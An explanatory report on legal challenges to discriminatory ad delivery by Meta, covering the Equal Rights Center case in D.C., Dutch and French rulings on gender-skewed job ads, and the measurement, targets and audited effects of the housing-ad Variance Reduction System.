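For disparate impact, Williams required the Equal Rights Center to identify a specific practice and connect it to a disparity. The practice is Meta's use of its delivery algorithm, and the disparity is that Black users are more likely to see certain ads. An audit with paired ads is well suited to showing this connection.

Meta had also argued that the complaint did not show the impact was unjustified. Williams did not examine possible justifications, so Meta can still offer one later. It would presumably say that it delivers the ads people find most relevant.

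The D.C. Human Rights Act sets an unusually strict test for that defence. A business must prove that it could not operate without the practice, and it cannot rely on higher costs, efficiency, customer preferences or the "comparative characteristics of one group" as opposed to another. Evidence that Black users on average click more on for-profit college ads would therefore be a poor defence in the district, though it might be more persuasive elsewhere. Meta could still argue that it responds only to each person's own interests and that the skew does not come from group averages.

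Meta already adjusts the delivery of its housing ads to reduce differences by sex and estimated race. This makes it harder for Meta to claim that it could not run an advertising business while doing the same for college ads.

#### Deceptive practices

The Equal Rights Center's second claim is about what Meta tells users. Meta has said that its system shows people the ads most relevant and valuable to them. The Center argues that these statements are misleading if the system also steers college ads by race, and that Meta should have disclosed the steering.

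The D.C. consumer law makes such a claim fairly easy to bring. The Equal Rights Center does not have to prove that Meta meant to mislead anyone, or that anyone was misled. Even a true statement can break the law if it leaves out an important fact and so tends to mislead. But the Center still has to prove the steering, because without it Meta's statements might be accurate.

Winning on this claim alone might also achieve less, because Meta could perhaps correct a misleading statement by disclosing how it delivers ads, without changing how it delivers them.

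#### Section 230 in the July 2025 order

Meta argued that both claims blamed it for other companies' ads. Williams applied the three-part *Barnes* test and focused on the last question, whether the claim concerned information that someone else had provided. Neither the Supreme Court nor the district's highest court had ruled on how to apply it. Williams therefore followed a 2024 decision by Judge Kravitz, of the same court, in a different case against Meta. Kravitz had held that Section 230 protects a platform only from harms that arise from particular third-party content.

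Applying that rule, Williams found that the alleged harm came "solely" from Meta steering the ads towards Black users. The colleges had written the ads, but the Equal Rights Center did not object to their content.

In a footnote, Williams also addressed the objection that the platform would have nothing to steer without the colleges' ads. Kravitz had already rejected similar reasoning. Section 230 does not protect a platform just because the harm would not have happened "but for" someone else's content. Nearly everything a platform does depends on content from others, so if that dependence were enough for immunity, a platform could openly sort ads by race.

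The reasoning is persuasive for ad delivery, but it has limited authority. It comes from a trial court, and Williams noted that the parties had not asked for a departure from Kravitz's rule. An appeals court could choose the broader view of publishing in *Force* and *M.P.*

The Consumer Federation of America is suing Meta over scam ads in the same court, and that case may also test the rule. Meta's *[Proposed] Order* (2026) asks a different judge to dismiss it permanently. The federation told the court in July that Section 230 does not give Meta "sweeping immunity", according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026). A scam ad can harm anyone who believes it, so this case concerns the content of ads more directly. Meta could win it without gaining protection for the way it delivers an honest college ad.

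#### What remains to prove

Williams ordered Meta to answer the complaint by 14 August 2025 and both sides to propose a timetable by 2 September. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc* lists the case as ongoing. The July 2025 order appears to be the latest published ruling as of late 2026.

The Equal Rights Center still has to link the evidence to Washington, D.C. Meta objected that the complaint did not say how many Black users there had received ads for for-profit colleges, or how many had attended one and done worse as a result. Williams said this was a question for later in the case. The 2024 audit used voters from North Carolina and Florida, so it supports an inference about Meta's system in general but does not measure ad delivery in Washington.

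The Equal Rights Center is asking the court to declare that Meta broke the law, permanently ban the practices, and award damages and civil penalties. It also wants an order to prevent future discrimination, which could require Meta to change how it delivers college ads.

### Europe: Global Witness's job ads

In the European Union, the challenge has come through equality bodies, which are public institutions that investigate discrimination complaints. The evidence came from Global Witness, a British campaign group that paid to run real job ads on Facebook and let the platform decide who saw them. In its first tests in Britain, men made up 96% of the people shown an ad for mechanics and 75% of those shown one for pilots, while women made up 95% of those shown an ad for nursery nurses and 77% for psychologists.

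Global Witness then ran ads in other countries in 2022 and 2023. A CNN report carried by KVIA lists tests in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa. Across the countries tested, men were 90.9% of the people who saw ads for jobs such as mechanic, and women were 78.6% of those who saw ads for jobs such as preschool teacher, according to MediaLaws. The ads came from the job site Indeed and used gender-neutral pictures and wording, a lawyer for the complainants told the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı (*Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, 2026).

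These gaps are so large that chance is an unlikely explanation, and the advertiser did not ask for them. But the tests do not rule out differences in qualification or interest, as a careful audit would. Most trained mechanics are men, and Global Witness, unlike Imana and colleagues, did not match similar jobs. In Europe, it became Meta's responsibility to answer whether such differences explained the gaps.

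### How the burden of proof moved to Meta

Under EU law, a company can justify indirect discrimination only by showing that the practice has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that several EU equality directives use similar definitions, but that the law is only partly harmonised, so details vary between countries.

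EU law also divides the burden of proof. If the complainant presents strong enough facts suggesting discrimination, the company has to prove that it did not discriminate. This matters a great deal when only the company has records of how its system works.

In 2023, Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, took Meta's Irish subsidiary to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, alleging discrimination by gender and age. On 18 February 2025, the institute found in Opinion 2025-17 that Meta had indirectly discriminated by gender in showing job ads to Dutch Facebook users.

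The complainants' law firm summarises the reasoning in Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination* (2025):

1. Showing job ads on Facebook is a service, so Dutch equal treatment law applies to the company that provides it.
2. Global Witness's tests were enough to create a presumption of indirect discrimination.
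3. Meta therefore had to disprove it, and failed.
4. Meta also had a duty to monitor how far its algorithm promotes stereotypes and to take measures against this. It did not show that it had done so.

The first step resembles the Equal Rights Center's argument that ads are part of the service Facebook provides. In both cases, the claimant can hold Meta responsible for how it treats users without showing that Meta is an employer or a college.

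Meta failed at the third step largely because it could not satisfy the institute that the skew in delivery reflected qualifications, or that it had tried to reduce the skew. A company that had monitored delivery by gender might have been able to show one or the other. Meta accepted that gender could be among the data its algorithm uses. The algorithm also learns from clicks, so it can learn stereotypes about what men and women want. According to MediaLaws, Meta did not refute the suggestion that using gender data could reinforce those stereotypes.

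The duty to monitor may be the most useful part of the opinion for other cases, because under it a platform cannot defend itself by saying it never checked. In an American disparate-impact case, by contrast, failing to monitor is not itself a violation, although it may leave the company with little evidence for its defence.

Meta accepts that gender data plays a part, yet the institute called the discrimination indirect. If a model uses a woman's sex as a reason not to show her a job ad, she could argue that this is direct discrimination, which European law rarely lets a company justify. However, she would need to know how much the model relied on gender data in delivering that particular ad, whereas a claim of indirect discrimination requires only evidence of the result.

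The institute did not find discrimination by age, although Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, told Anadolu Ajansı that the tests had also shown ads reaching some age groups more than others. Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no authority over it, but the institute still ruled on the service Meta provided to Dutch users.

The Dutch reasoning may not apply easily in every EU country. The EU directive on equal treatment of men and women in goods and services excludes advertising content, education and employment. A platform in another country could argue that job ads fall within these exclusions. A complainant could answer that ad delivery is not content, much as the Equal Rights Center argues under Section 230, or rely on national law that goes further than the directive.

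### The French decision

Complaints by Global Witness and the French women's rights foundation Fondation des Femmes led to a similar result in France. On 10 October 2025 the Défenseur des droits, the country's rights watchdog, decided that Facebook's system for distributing job ads treats users differently because of their gender, which it called indirect discrimination, according to HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* (2025).

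The watchdog recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France make sure job ads reach people without discrimination, and gave them three months to respond with measures. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that Meta rejected the ruling in early November. Meta had replied to the original complaints by citing its limits on advertiser targeting, which covered both France and the Netherlands, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination* (2023).

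Neither decision is legally binding. The Dutch institute gives opinions, which courts take seriously but do not have to follow. The French watchdog makes recommendations. If a company ignores them, the watchdog can publish a report on the refusal and give its views to a court hearing a related case, but it cannot impose a fine. KVIA correctly reports that the Dutch institute said Facebook must revise its algorithm, but readers could wrongly infer that the institute can enforce this.

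The three months in France ended in January 2026. Anadolu Ajansı's account of both cases, published that October, mentions no penalty, court judgment or change to the algorithm. Bannor still considered the Dutch opinion a precedent, because no large technology company had previously had to answer under a European country's equal treatment law. The complainants had also gone to the data protection authorities in both countries, which can impose fines, but only for breaches of data protection law.

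### How the routes compare

The routes differ in how much the claimant must prove and in what happens if the claimant succeeds.

| Route | What the claimant must show | Who can act | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Fair Housing Act | Disparate treatment, or an unjustified disparate impact on access to housing | Federal government, injured people and some organisations | Court orders, damages and civil penalties |
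| US Title VII | That the platform counts as an employment agency or otherwise falls under the law, and that it discriminated | Employment commission, or workers after filing a charge | Court orders and back pay, with further damages for intentional discrimination |
| D.C. Human Rights Act, through consumer law | That ads are part of a service to users, and that race affected delivery or delivery had an unjustified impact | D.C. government, consumers and public interest groups | Court orders, damages and civil penalties |
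| D.C. consumer law on deception | A misleading statement or omission about an important fact | The same | The same, though corrected statements might be enough |
| Dutch equal treatment law | Facts that create a presumption of discrimination, which the company then fails to disprove | Affected people and organisations | A non-binding opinion, or a separate case in the civil courts |
| French discrimination law, through the watchdog | Facts that suggest discrimination | People and groups who complain to the watchdog | A non-binding recommendation and publicity, or a separate court case |

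It is particularly difficult to establish who can sue over ad delivery, because people rarely know which ads they missed. US federal courts require a claimant to show a personal injury, and appeals courts have reached different results in housing cases about targeting. In 2023 one court allowed Rosemarie Vargas to sue Facebook. She had looked for a flat on the site and compared her results with those of a white friend, who saw more ads. In 2025 another court rejected Neuhtah Opiotennione's claim against apartment companies that had limited Facebook ads by age, because she had not shown that the limits injured her personally.

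D.C. consumer law reduces this problem by letting a public interest organisation sue on behalf of a group of consumers if it has a close enough connection to their interests. Meta argued that the Equal Rights Center had not identified specific consumers who could have sued for themselves, and that Black Facebook and Instagram users in the district were too broad a group. Williams rejected both arguments. An organisation with a good audit can therefore bring a case in D.C. without first finding a user who can prove she missed a particular ad.

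For the bus company's ad, a complaint in the Netherlands would be the easiest to win, because an audit can shift the burden of proof to Meta. But winning would not force Meta to change anything unless a court then took up the case. A claim under D.C. law would be slower and would probably involve a long dispute over Section 230, but it could end in an order that Meta has to obey. The judge would have to decide what the order should require. An order that only told Meta to stop discriminating would be hard to enforce, because even a fair system will rarely deliver an ad to exactly equal shares of men and women, and Meta and the claimants would soon disagree about how large a gap is allowed.

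## Setting a numerical limit on skew: the Meta settlement

Under their 2022 settlement, Meta and the US Justice Department agreed on a numerical limit to skew in the delivery of housing ads. Meta then had to show a set share of these ads to audiences similar in make-up to those eligible to see them. A federal court could enforce this without proof, for each ad, that Meta intended a skew or that users' interests did not explain it.

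### What the two sides agreed

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) took effect on 27 June 2022. Meta denied wrongdoing but paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act at the time. It also agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which would make the audience that saw a housing ad more like the audience that could have seen it. The agreement defined housing ads broadly, to include ads for mortgages, home insurance and appraisals.

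The agreement at first contained no limit, but gave the two sides until December 2022 to negotiate one while Meta built the system and reported to the Justice Department every month. If they failed, the agreement would lapse and both sides would return to their earlier legal positions. After a short extension, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) told the court on 9 January that the two sides had agreed on targets. This extended the agreement to 27 June 2026.

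This sequence let the department learn what VRS could do before accepting a target. It also means the targets probably reflect what Meta's engineers could achieve. Neither the agreement nor the letter to the court explains why a particular amount of skew should be acceptable.

### How the settlement measures skew

The settlement compares an ad's impressions with a baseline called the eligible ratio. For a given group, such as women:

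eligible ratio = impressions of any ads shown to eligible women in the past 30 days / impressions of any ads shown to all eligible people in the past 30 days

The baseline therefore gives more weight to people who see more ads. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women are eligible to see a landlord's ad, and over the past month each man saw 300 ads and each woman saw 200. Men account for 300,000 of the 500,000 impressions, so their eligible ratio is 60%. If 60% of the ad's impressions go to men, it matches the baseline exactly, although half of the eligible people are women.

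The weighting is reasonable because a platform can show an ad only to people who open the app. But it also means a group that spends less time on Facebook can see every housing ad less often without this counting as skew under the settlement.

The baseline also reveals skew caused by rival bids, which a paired-ads audit mostly misses. If shops outbid the landlord for women, women see as many ads as before but fewer from the landlord, and the settlement's measure counts this as skew.

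The second quantity describes the ad itself:

delivery ratio = impressions of this ad shown to women / all impressions of this ad

Variance is half the sum of the differences between the two ratios, ignoring whether each difference is positive or negative:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose the eligible ratio is 50% men and 50% women, but 40% of the ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women. The variance is ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1, or 10%. If the ad had 1,000 impressions, Meta would have to move 100 of them from women to men to match the eligible ratio. The sum is halved because it counts each misplaced impression twice, as one too many for women and one too few for men. The settlement calls this measure the Earth Mover's Distance, after the amount of earth someone would have to move to turn one pile into another.

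For sex, Meta uses what people report in their profiles and leaves out anyone whose sex it does not know. For race, it uses BISG estimates and adds up the differences for four groups: African American, Hispanic, white and other.

An ad can have a low variance and still exclude a whole group. Suppose Black users account for 8% of the eligible impressions in a mostly white area. If the ad is shown to no Black users and their share goes to white users instead, the variance is ½ × (0.08 + 0.08), or 8%, which is within a 10% limit.

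Measuring sex and race separately can also conceal a skew. Suppose the eligible impressions are split equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men, but 10% of the ad's actual impressions go to Black women, 40% to Black men, 40% to white women and 10% to white men. Women still receive half of the impressions, and so do Black users, so both variances are zero, even though Black women receive less than half of their share.

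The Fair Housing Act also bans discrimination based on religion, disability, national origin and whether someone has children. VRS measures none of these, so a model that withheld housing ads from parents could have met every target.

### The coverage targets

Coverage is the percentage of Meta's housing ads in a four-month period whose variance is no higher than a threshold. The settlement uses thresholds of 5% and 10%, and its coverage targets rose in three stages during 2023. The last column gives the coverage for May to August 2024 from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's compliance.

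| Ads counted | Variance limit | Target, April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target, December 2023 onward | Reported, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 impressions | Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Over 1,000 impressions | Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Over 1,000 impressions | Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Over 1,000 impressions | Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |
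| At least 300 impressions | Sex, 10% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| At least 300 impressions | Sex, 5% | 68.5% | 73.4% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| At least 300 impressions | Estimated race, 10% | 69.7% | 74.0% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| At least 300 impressions | Estimated race, 5% | 48.5% | 52.6% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta also met the targets from January to April 2024, though more narrowly. Guidehouse reported that 81.4% of ads with at least 300 impressions were within the 10% limit for estimated race, compared with a target of 80.1%.

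Some tolerance is reasonable because the audience of an ad with few impressions can differ from the baseline by chance. If the baseline is 50/50 and a coin toss decides whether each impression goes to a man or a woman, an ad with 300 impressions will exceed 5% variance about 1 time in 12. With 1,000 impressions, that falls to about 1 time in 600, so chance cannot justify allowing 15.5% of the larger ads to exceed 5% variance by sex. The targets are looser for race, where there are four groups to match and Meta has to estimate who belongs to each.

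The settlement set no limit on the variance of ads that missed the threshold. Up to 19% of ads with over 1,000 impressions could exceed 10% variance by race, and an ad at 50% counted no worse than one at 11%. Ads with fewer than 300 impressions did not count.

Missing a target also had few immediate consequences. The agreement set no automatic fine, but Meta would have had to explain the failure and how it would fix it. The department could start a formal dispute over the targets only after two failures in a row, and the court could eventually settle that dispute with an order.

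### How VRS changes who sees an ad

Meta describes VRS in its technical paper as a way to bring the demographics of the people who see an ad closer to those of its eligible audience. Timmaraju and colleagues, the engineers who built it, write that people increasingly treat differences in impressions as a possible sign of algorithmic bias, and that other definitions of fairness could also apply to personalised ads. Meta thus presents VRS as correcting an outcome, without conceding that the outcome was discriminatory.

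The system works on an ad while it is running:

1. The advertiser labels the ad as housing, and Meta starts to deliver it.
2. Once enough people have seen the ad, VRS counts its impressions by sex and estimated race. It adds random noise to the counts, a technique called differential privacy, to make it harder for anyone to work out an individual's estimated race from them.
3. VRS compares these counts with the eligible ratio, which Meta estimates from a sample of about 6,000 eligible users.
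4. Each time the ad could enter an auction, a model chooses to raise or lower the bid for that particular user.
5. After a further batch of impressions, VRS counts again and updates the variance. This continues until the campaign ends.

The model that changes the bid receives the latest variance figures and an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises Meta's data about the user, but it does not receive the user's sex or race. Meta trained the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for choices that lead to a desired result, here a lower variance. Meta says the training was "offline", so the model learned from records of past deliveries. If an ad is reaching too few women, the model raises the bid for the kinds of users where higher bids have tended to close such gaps.

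This can work only if the embedding contains information about sex and race. Otherwise, the users who got higher bids would have the same mix of sex and race as everyone else, and the makeup of the audience would not change. VRS depends on the same sort of proxies that allow an ordinary delivery model to skew an ad.

Changing the bid can reverse both results in the bus company's invented auction, where the ad scored 0.22 for a man and 0.12 for a woman, and the best rival ad scored 0.15. If VRS multiplied the $10 bid by 1.4 for a user who resembles the women the ad is missing, the ad would score 14 × 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.16 and win. If VRS multiplied the bid by 0.6 for a user who resembles the men, the ad would score 6 × 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.14 and lose.

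Both changes make the audience more balanced, but the first shows the job ad to a woman who would have missed it, while the second only keeps it from a man. The bus company would not know which had happened, because Meta does not tell advertisers how VRS has changed their bids or what the changes cost.

### Counting impressions instead of people

In their 2025 evaluation, Imana and colleagues identify three gaps in the settlement's terms that would let Meta meet its targets without giving more people a chance to see housing ads. The simplest gap comes from counting impressions.

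Suppose the eligible ratio is 50% for each sex, and an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Men and women each account for 100 impressions, so the variance is zero and the ad counts as balanced. If the variance were based on people reached instead of impressions, men would make up 100 of the 101 people, or 99%. The variance would then be ½ × (|0.5 − 0.99| + |0.5 − 0.01|), or about 0.49, close to the highest value possible with a 50/50 baseline.

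No real ad is likely to be that extreme, but repetition could plausibly help VRS meet its target. When VRS needs more impressions among women, the easiest to win may be with women who use Facebook heavily or often click on ads, some of whom will already have seen the ad. Showing it to one of them a fourth time reduces the variance as much as showing it to a woman who hasn't seen it, though it does much less good.

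Imana and colleagues recommend calculating variance from reach. Meta already reports reach to advertisers, so it would not need to collect new data. The baseline would also have to change from a share of past impressions to a share of eligible people. Meta could reasonably object that it would then be held responsible for not reaching people who rarely open the app. Counting only people who were active while the ad was running would address much of that objection.

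### Counting small ads the same as large ones

Coverage weights every ad above the minimum size equally, so an ad with a million impressions counts no more toward the target than an ad with a thousand. Meta could therefore apply VRS carefully to small landlords' ads, leave the biggest campaigns alone, and still comply.

To estimate how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues sampled about 33,000 US political ads from 2024, for which Meta publishes spending and impressions. The ads had 1.3 billion impressions, most of them from a small number of large campaigns. The 81% target for race allows Meta to leave out 19% of ads. If Meta left out the largest ads in the sample, 78.9% of all impressions would fall outside the limit, compared with about 19% if it left out ads at random.

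The 5% limit for race is weaker still, because it lets Meta leave out 39% of the larger ads. Leaving out the largest 39% of the sample would exempt 90.3% of the impressions.

The calculation assumes that spending on housing ads is about as uneven as spending on political ads. It also describes only what the terms allowed, and there is no evidence that Meta exploited them. The 2024 coverage figures are weak evidence that it did not, because ads with over 1,000 impressions did better on every measure than the wider group with at least 300. However, we can learn little from that comparison about the largest campaigns, because an ad can pass 1,000 impressions for less than $20.

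Imana and colleagues propose setting a separate coverage target for each size of ad. Large ads have the least random variation and give VRS the most time to correct a skew, so there is less reason to tolerate a high variance in them.

### Levelling down

A platform can balance an ad's audience by showing the ad to more people in the underrepresented group or to fewer in the overrepresented group. If an ad reaches 600 men and 400 women, for example, the platform could equalize the numbers by showing it to 200 fewer men, without reaching any more women. The settlement does not forbid this second approach, known as levelling down.

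*Fairness in Online Ad Delivery* (Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2024) used simulations of a simplified ad market. According to Imana and colleagues, it found that fairness rules can cause levelling down unless the platform explicitly bears part of the cost. A rule can also prevent levelling down directly by requiring that total impressions do not fall, but the settlement contains neither safeguard.

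Levelling down may have some benefit in housing. If one flat is available, a woman who has seen the ad has a better chance of getting it when fewer men apply. But this doesn't help the women who never learn about the flat, and they were the reason for the lawsuit. The landlord also gets fewer applicants for the same money, so the ad is less worth buying.

### Testing VRS from outside

Only an experiment can show whether the system Meta built had these effects. An outsider cannot run a real housing ad without VRS, because Meta requires the housing label and may reject an ad that lacks it. Imana and colleagues instead advertised other things, running each ad once with no label and once labelled as housing, which should switch VRS on.

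They used six ads: a hair product associated with Black women, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They tested each ad for variance by race and by sex with three audiences, for 36 pairs in all. Each audience came from North Carolina voter records and contained equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The ads each ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and received about 1,500 impressions on average.

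VRS greatly reduced racial skew. Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the label, but with the label it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without VRS, or 83%, which is close to the 84.5% that the settlement requires for larger ads. These six ads are not a representative sample of housing ads, but the result is a reason to doubt that VRS produced all the coverage that Meta reports for sex.

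VRS brought an improvement, but the ads with it reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02% more. Both ads in a pair had the same budget, so these figures largely reflect the same effect. A landlord whose budget would have reached 10,000 people without VRS would reach about 9,000 with it.

The team looked for levelling down in the six pairs that used the hair product ad. VRS shifted the ad away from Black users and women, as intended. But in four of the six pairs, white users or men also saw less of the ad, so the advertiser paid as much as before and reached fewer people in both groups. In a fifth pair, one group lost many viewers and the other did not gain a corresponding number.

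Requiring a platform to show an ad to people it would otherwise have passed over naturally adds some cost. But VRS seems to cost more than necessary. In a further test by the team, splitting the budget between groups reached more people for the same money.

### Job and credit ads

Meta chose to extend VRS beyond housing. In October 2023, it announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) that VRS now applied to employment and credit ads in the United States and would soon apply to housing and employment ads in Canada. The settlement covered only housing, so the extension had no public targets.

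Imana and colleagues tested the extension by running the hair product ad with each label.

| Label on the ad | Black share of impressions |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The team estimated the eligible ratio for Black users at 42%. The ad labelled as housing came close to that, but the versions labelled as employment and credit were more than 10 points away and much closer to the unlabelled ad. A bus company that correctly labelled its job ad as employment might therefore have had far less protection from skew than a landlord did.

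This test used one ad with three audiences, so it does not establish how VRS treats job ads in general. Meta is more likely to have applied VRS less strongly where no court required it to meet a target than VRS is to have worked poorly because it was trained to correct real job ads and this ad was for a hair product. The ad was not for housing either, and VRS worked when it was labeled as a housing ad.

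### Weak points in the experiments

The most obvious difficulty is that the team did not know Meta's baseline, because outsiders cannot see how many ads each group received in the past month. The team instead averaged the delivery ratios of the ads that had VRS on, which gave an estimated baseline of 42% Black, 58% white, 45% male and 55% female. This is somewhat circular, because the ads with VRS are bound to lie fairly close to their own average.

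As a separate check, the team uploaded each group's names separately and asked Meta how many it could match to accounts. The matched audience was about 43% Black, 57% white, 45% male and 55% female, almost the same as the estimated baseline. These figures count people rather than past impressions, and Meta gives only ranges, but they make it unlikely that the circular estimate produced the result. The estimate also cannot explain why ads as different as hair products and golf reached similar audiences once VRS was on.

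Another weakness is that the two ads in each pair went to different audiences, so that they would not compete with each other, and one ad may therefore have faced stronger competition from other advertisers. Because the team drew the audiences at random, this should add noise without favouring either version, and noise is very unlikely to produce the same result for race 18 times out of 18. Noise could more easily explain the differences in reach and cost, which were smaller and did not go in the same direction in every pair.

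The ads were also not for housing. The team chose some because they would skew strongly, and correcting a larger skew probably reduces reach more, so an ordinary ad for a flat might lose less than 10% of its reach. Every campaign was small, so the experiments cannot show whether Meta treats large advertisers differently.

The housing label may do more than switch on VRS, and the study does not separate the effect of VRS from that of other changes. Meta has said that it removed protected traits in users' profiles from the models that deliver housing, job and credit ads. That could make predictions less accurate and ads more expensive even without VRS, so it might explain part of the extra cost. It probably does not explain the fall in racial variance, because the employment and credit labels should bring the same change but had little effect.

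Imana and colleagues also miscalculated the effect of VRS on reach and cost for men in the published paper. They have since issued a corrected version and say that their conclusions stand. The correction matters mainly for the evidence of levelling down, because three of the four pairs in which both groups lost exposure compare men with women. The count of four comes from the corrected version, but it is based on six pairs for a single ad and is much less certain than the finding that VRS reduces racial variance.

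The experiments give good evidence that VRS did what the settlement required for housing ads, and reasonable evidence that it reduced advertisers' audiences. They don't show how often levelling down occurred with real housing ads. Meta could answer that by comparing housing ads with VRS on and off and publishing the number of people reached in each group.

### After court oversight

The court's oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. The order to run VRS and the government's promise not to sue Meta over the same allegations lasted only for the term of the agreement. The government permanently gave up only the claims it had when the agreement took effect in June 2022. It could in principle sue over housing ads that Meta has delivered since then, although its retreat from disparate impact makes this unlikely for now.

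Public sources do not establish whether Meta still uses VRS. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), published by the American nonprofit Upturn, described it as in use in July 2025. Meta's announcement describing VRS was still online in July 2026, but Meta had not updated it since December 2023. Meta appears not to have announced that it had ended the system or would keep it.

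In August 2026, Meta's *Discriminatory Practices* rules still required advertisers to label housing, job and financial ads and to use approved targeting options. The label used to trigger VRS. But these rules don't show whether VRS is still running either, because Meta could switch it off and keep the label and targeting limits.

The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five compliance reports, the latest covering May to August 2024. Meta owed a report every four months, so about five more should have followed before the term ended. Without them, the public cannot tell whether Meta kept meeting its targets in the last 22 months of the term.

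The settlement no longer requires Meta to reach any level of coverage, submit to a reviewer or answer to the court. If VRS is still running, Meta decides how. Housing ads would then be in the same position as job and credit ads have been since 2023, and the one published test of the labels for job and credit ads found that they made little difference.

Meta has a legal reason to keep VRS. If it dropped the system, someone suing over a skewed housing ad could point out that Meta had run a less discriminatory system for more than three years and still sold ads. But VRS raises costs for advertisers, which gives Meta a commercial reason to weaken it, and Meta could do so without anyone outside the company noticing right away.

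An outsider could check whether VRS still works by repeating the 2025 experiment with three pairs of the hair product ad, which would cost $120 at $20 an ad. If the housing label still brought the Black share of impressions down from over 60% to near the baseline, VRS would almost certainly still be working. If the label made no difference, a careful auditor would try other ads and larger audiences before asking Meta to explain the result.

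## Other ways to constrain delivery, and who pays

VRS balances an ad's audience by changing its bids, which raised the cost of reaching each person by about 12% in the 2025 tests. A regulator or platform could instead divide the budget between groups, add a limit to the auction, stop predicting clicks for certain ads, or require an ad to reach a minimum number of people. The options differ in who loses money and in whether the platform has to know each user's sex or race.

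### Splitting the budget

The simplest alternative is to divide an ad's budget among groups and run a separate campaign for each. The platform then can't spend the whole budget on men, because part of it pays only for showing the ad to women.

Imana and colleagues compared this with VRS in 36 experiments, using the six ads from their test of VRS. In each experiment, one campaign used VRS and had a budget of $20. Four others ran the same ad with $5 each, and each targeted one group: Black women, Black men, white women or white men. For every group, the split campaigns reached more people than VRS in the vast majority of comparisons. Since the total budget was the same, each person cost less to reach.

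The result may overstate the advantage of splitting. The VRS ads carried the housing label, which may raise costs in other ways, and the split campaigns didn't need it. But the result shows that a balanced audience can cost less than it does under VRS.

Splitting an ad budget equally between groups gives them equal exposure only if they cost the same to reach, as Nasr and Tschantz (2019) point out in *Bidding Strategies with Gender Nondiscrimination Constraints for Online Ad Auctions*. Suppose it costs $5 to reach 1,000 men and $10 to reach 1,000 women. Spending $10 on each group reaches 2,000 men and 1,000 women. To reach equal numbers with the same $20, the platform would have to spend $6.67 on men and $13.33 on women, which reaches about 1,333 of each. That is 333 more women and 667 fewer men than under the equal split.

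Groups also differ in size. If Black users are 8% of the eligible audience, spending half the budget on them would create a new skew. To match the eligible audience, the platform needs to allow for both size and cost:

group's budget = total budget × (group's share × its cost per person) / (sum of share × cost for all groups)

Costs change from day to day, so the platform would have to update these budgets while the ad runs.

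### What the voter-list experiments add

In *Advertising for Demographically Fair Outcomes* (2020), Gelauff, Goel and colleagues had already tried a more elaborate version. They ran Facebook ads inviting residents of Durham and Greensboro, North Carolina, to vote on which local projects their city should fund. They wanted the people who voted to match each city's adults by race and age, so they measured votes instead of views. They used a code in each link to record which campaign a voter came from, and asked about race and age in a survey after the vote.

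They first had to find a way to aim a campaign at one group. The table shows how well four attempts to reach Black residents worked.

| Audience | City | Black share of adults | Black share of the campaign's voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's African American affinity category | Durham | 37% | 21% |
| Lookalike audience based on Black voters | Durham | 37% | 21% |
| Uploaded list of Black voters | Durham | 37% | 69% |
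| Uploaded list of Black voters | Greensboro | 41% | 70% |

Budget-splitting depends on sorting people accurately. If only 21% of the voters each available campaign brings in are Black, no division of the budget can raise that share to 37%. The affinity category sorted people so poorly that an ad aimed at the whole city brought in more Black voters per dollar. A platform that relied on BISG with a 50% cut-off could also do badly, since half the people it classed as Black in the North Carolina test were not Black. Delivery could then spend much of the money meant for Black users on the white users in that group.

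Splitting also becomes expensive when there are many groups. Two races, three age bands and two sexes make 12 groups, each with its own campaign. Gelauff and colleagues found small campaigns cost more per vote and gave less predictable results. Their algorithm combines the groups into a few larger campaigns and sets a budget for each. In a simulation based on the Greensboro data, four campaigns were enough to give 11 of the 12 groups their full share of the votes, or to give all 12 at least 70% of it. The method assumes that the platform divides each campaign's money among its groups in stable proportions, which Facebook roughly did.

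Equal exposure may still produce unequal results. In Greensboro, votes per dollar differed more than sixfold between the campaign for Black voters and the one for other voters. In the simulations in *Beyond Distributive Justice* (2026), limits on exposure brought the gap between groups close to zero, but they controlled only who saw an ad, not how well different people could understand it. The bus company could aim for equal applications instead of equal views, but it would need to know its applicants' sex or race and might have to spend far more on one group.

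### Sorting people in order to treat them equally

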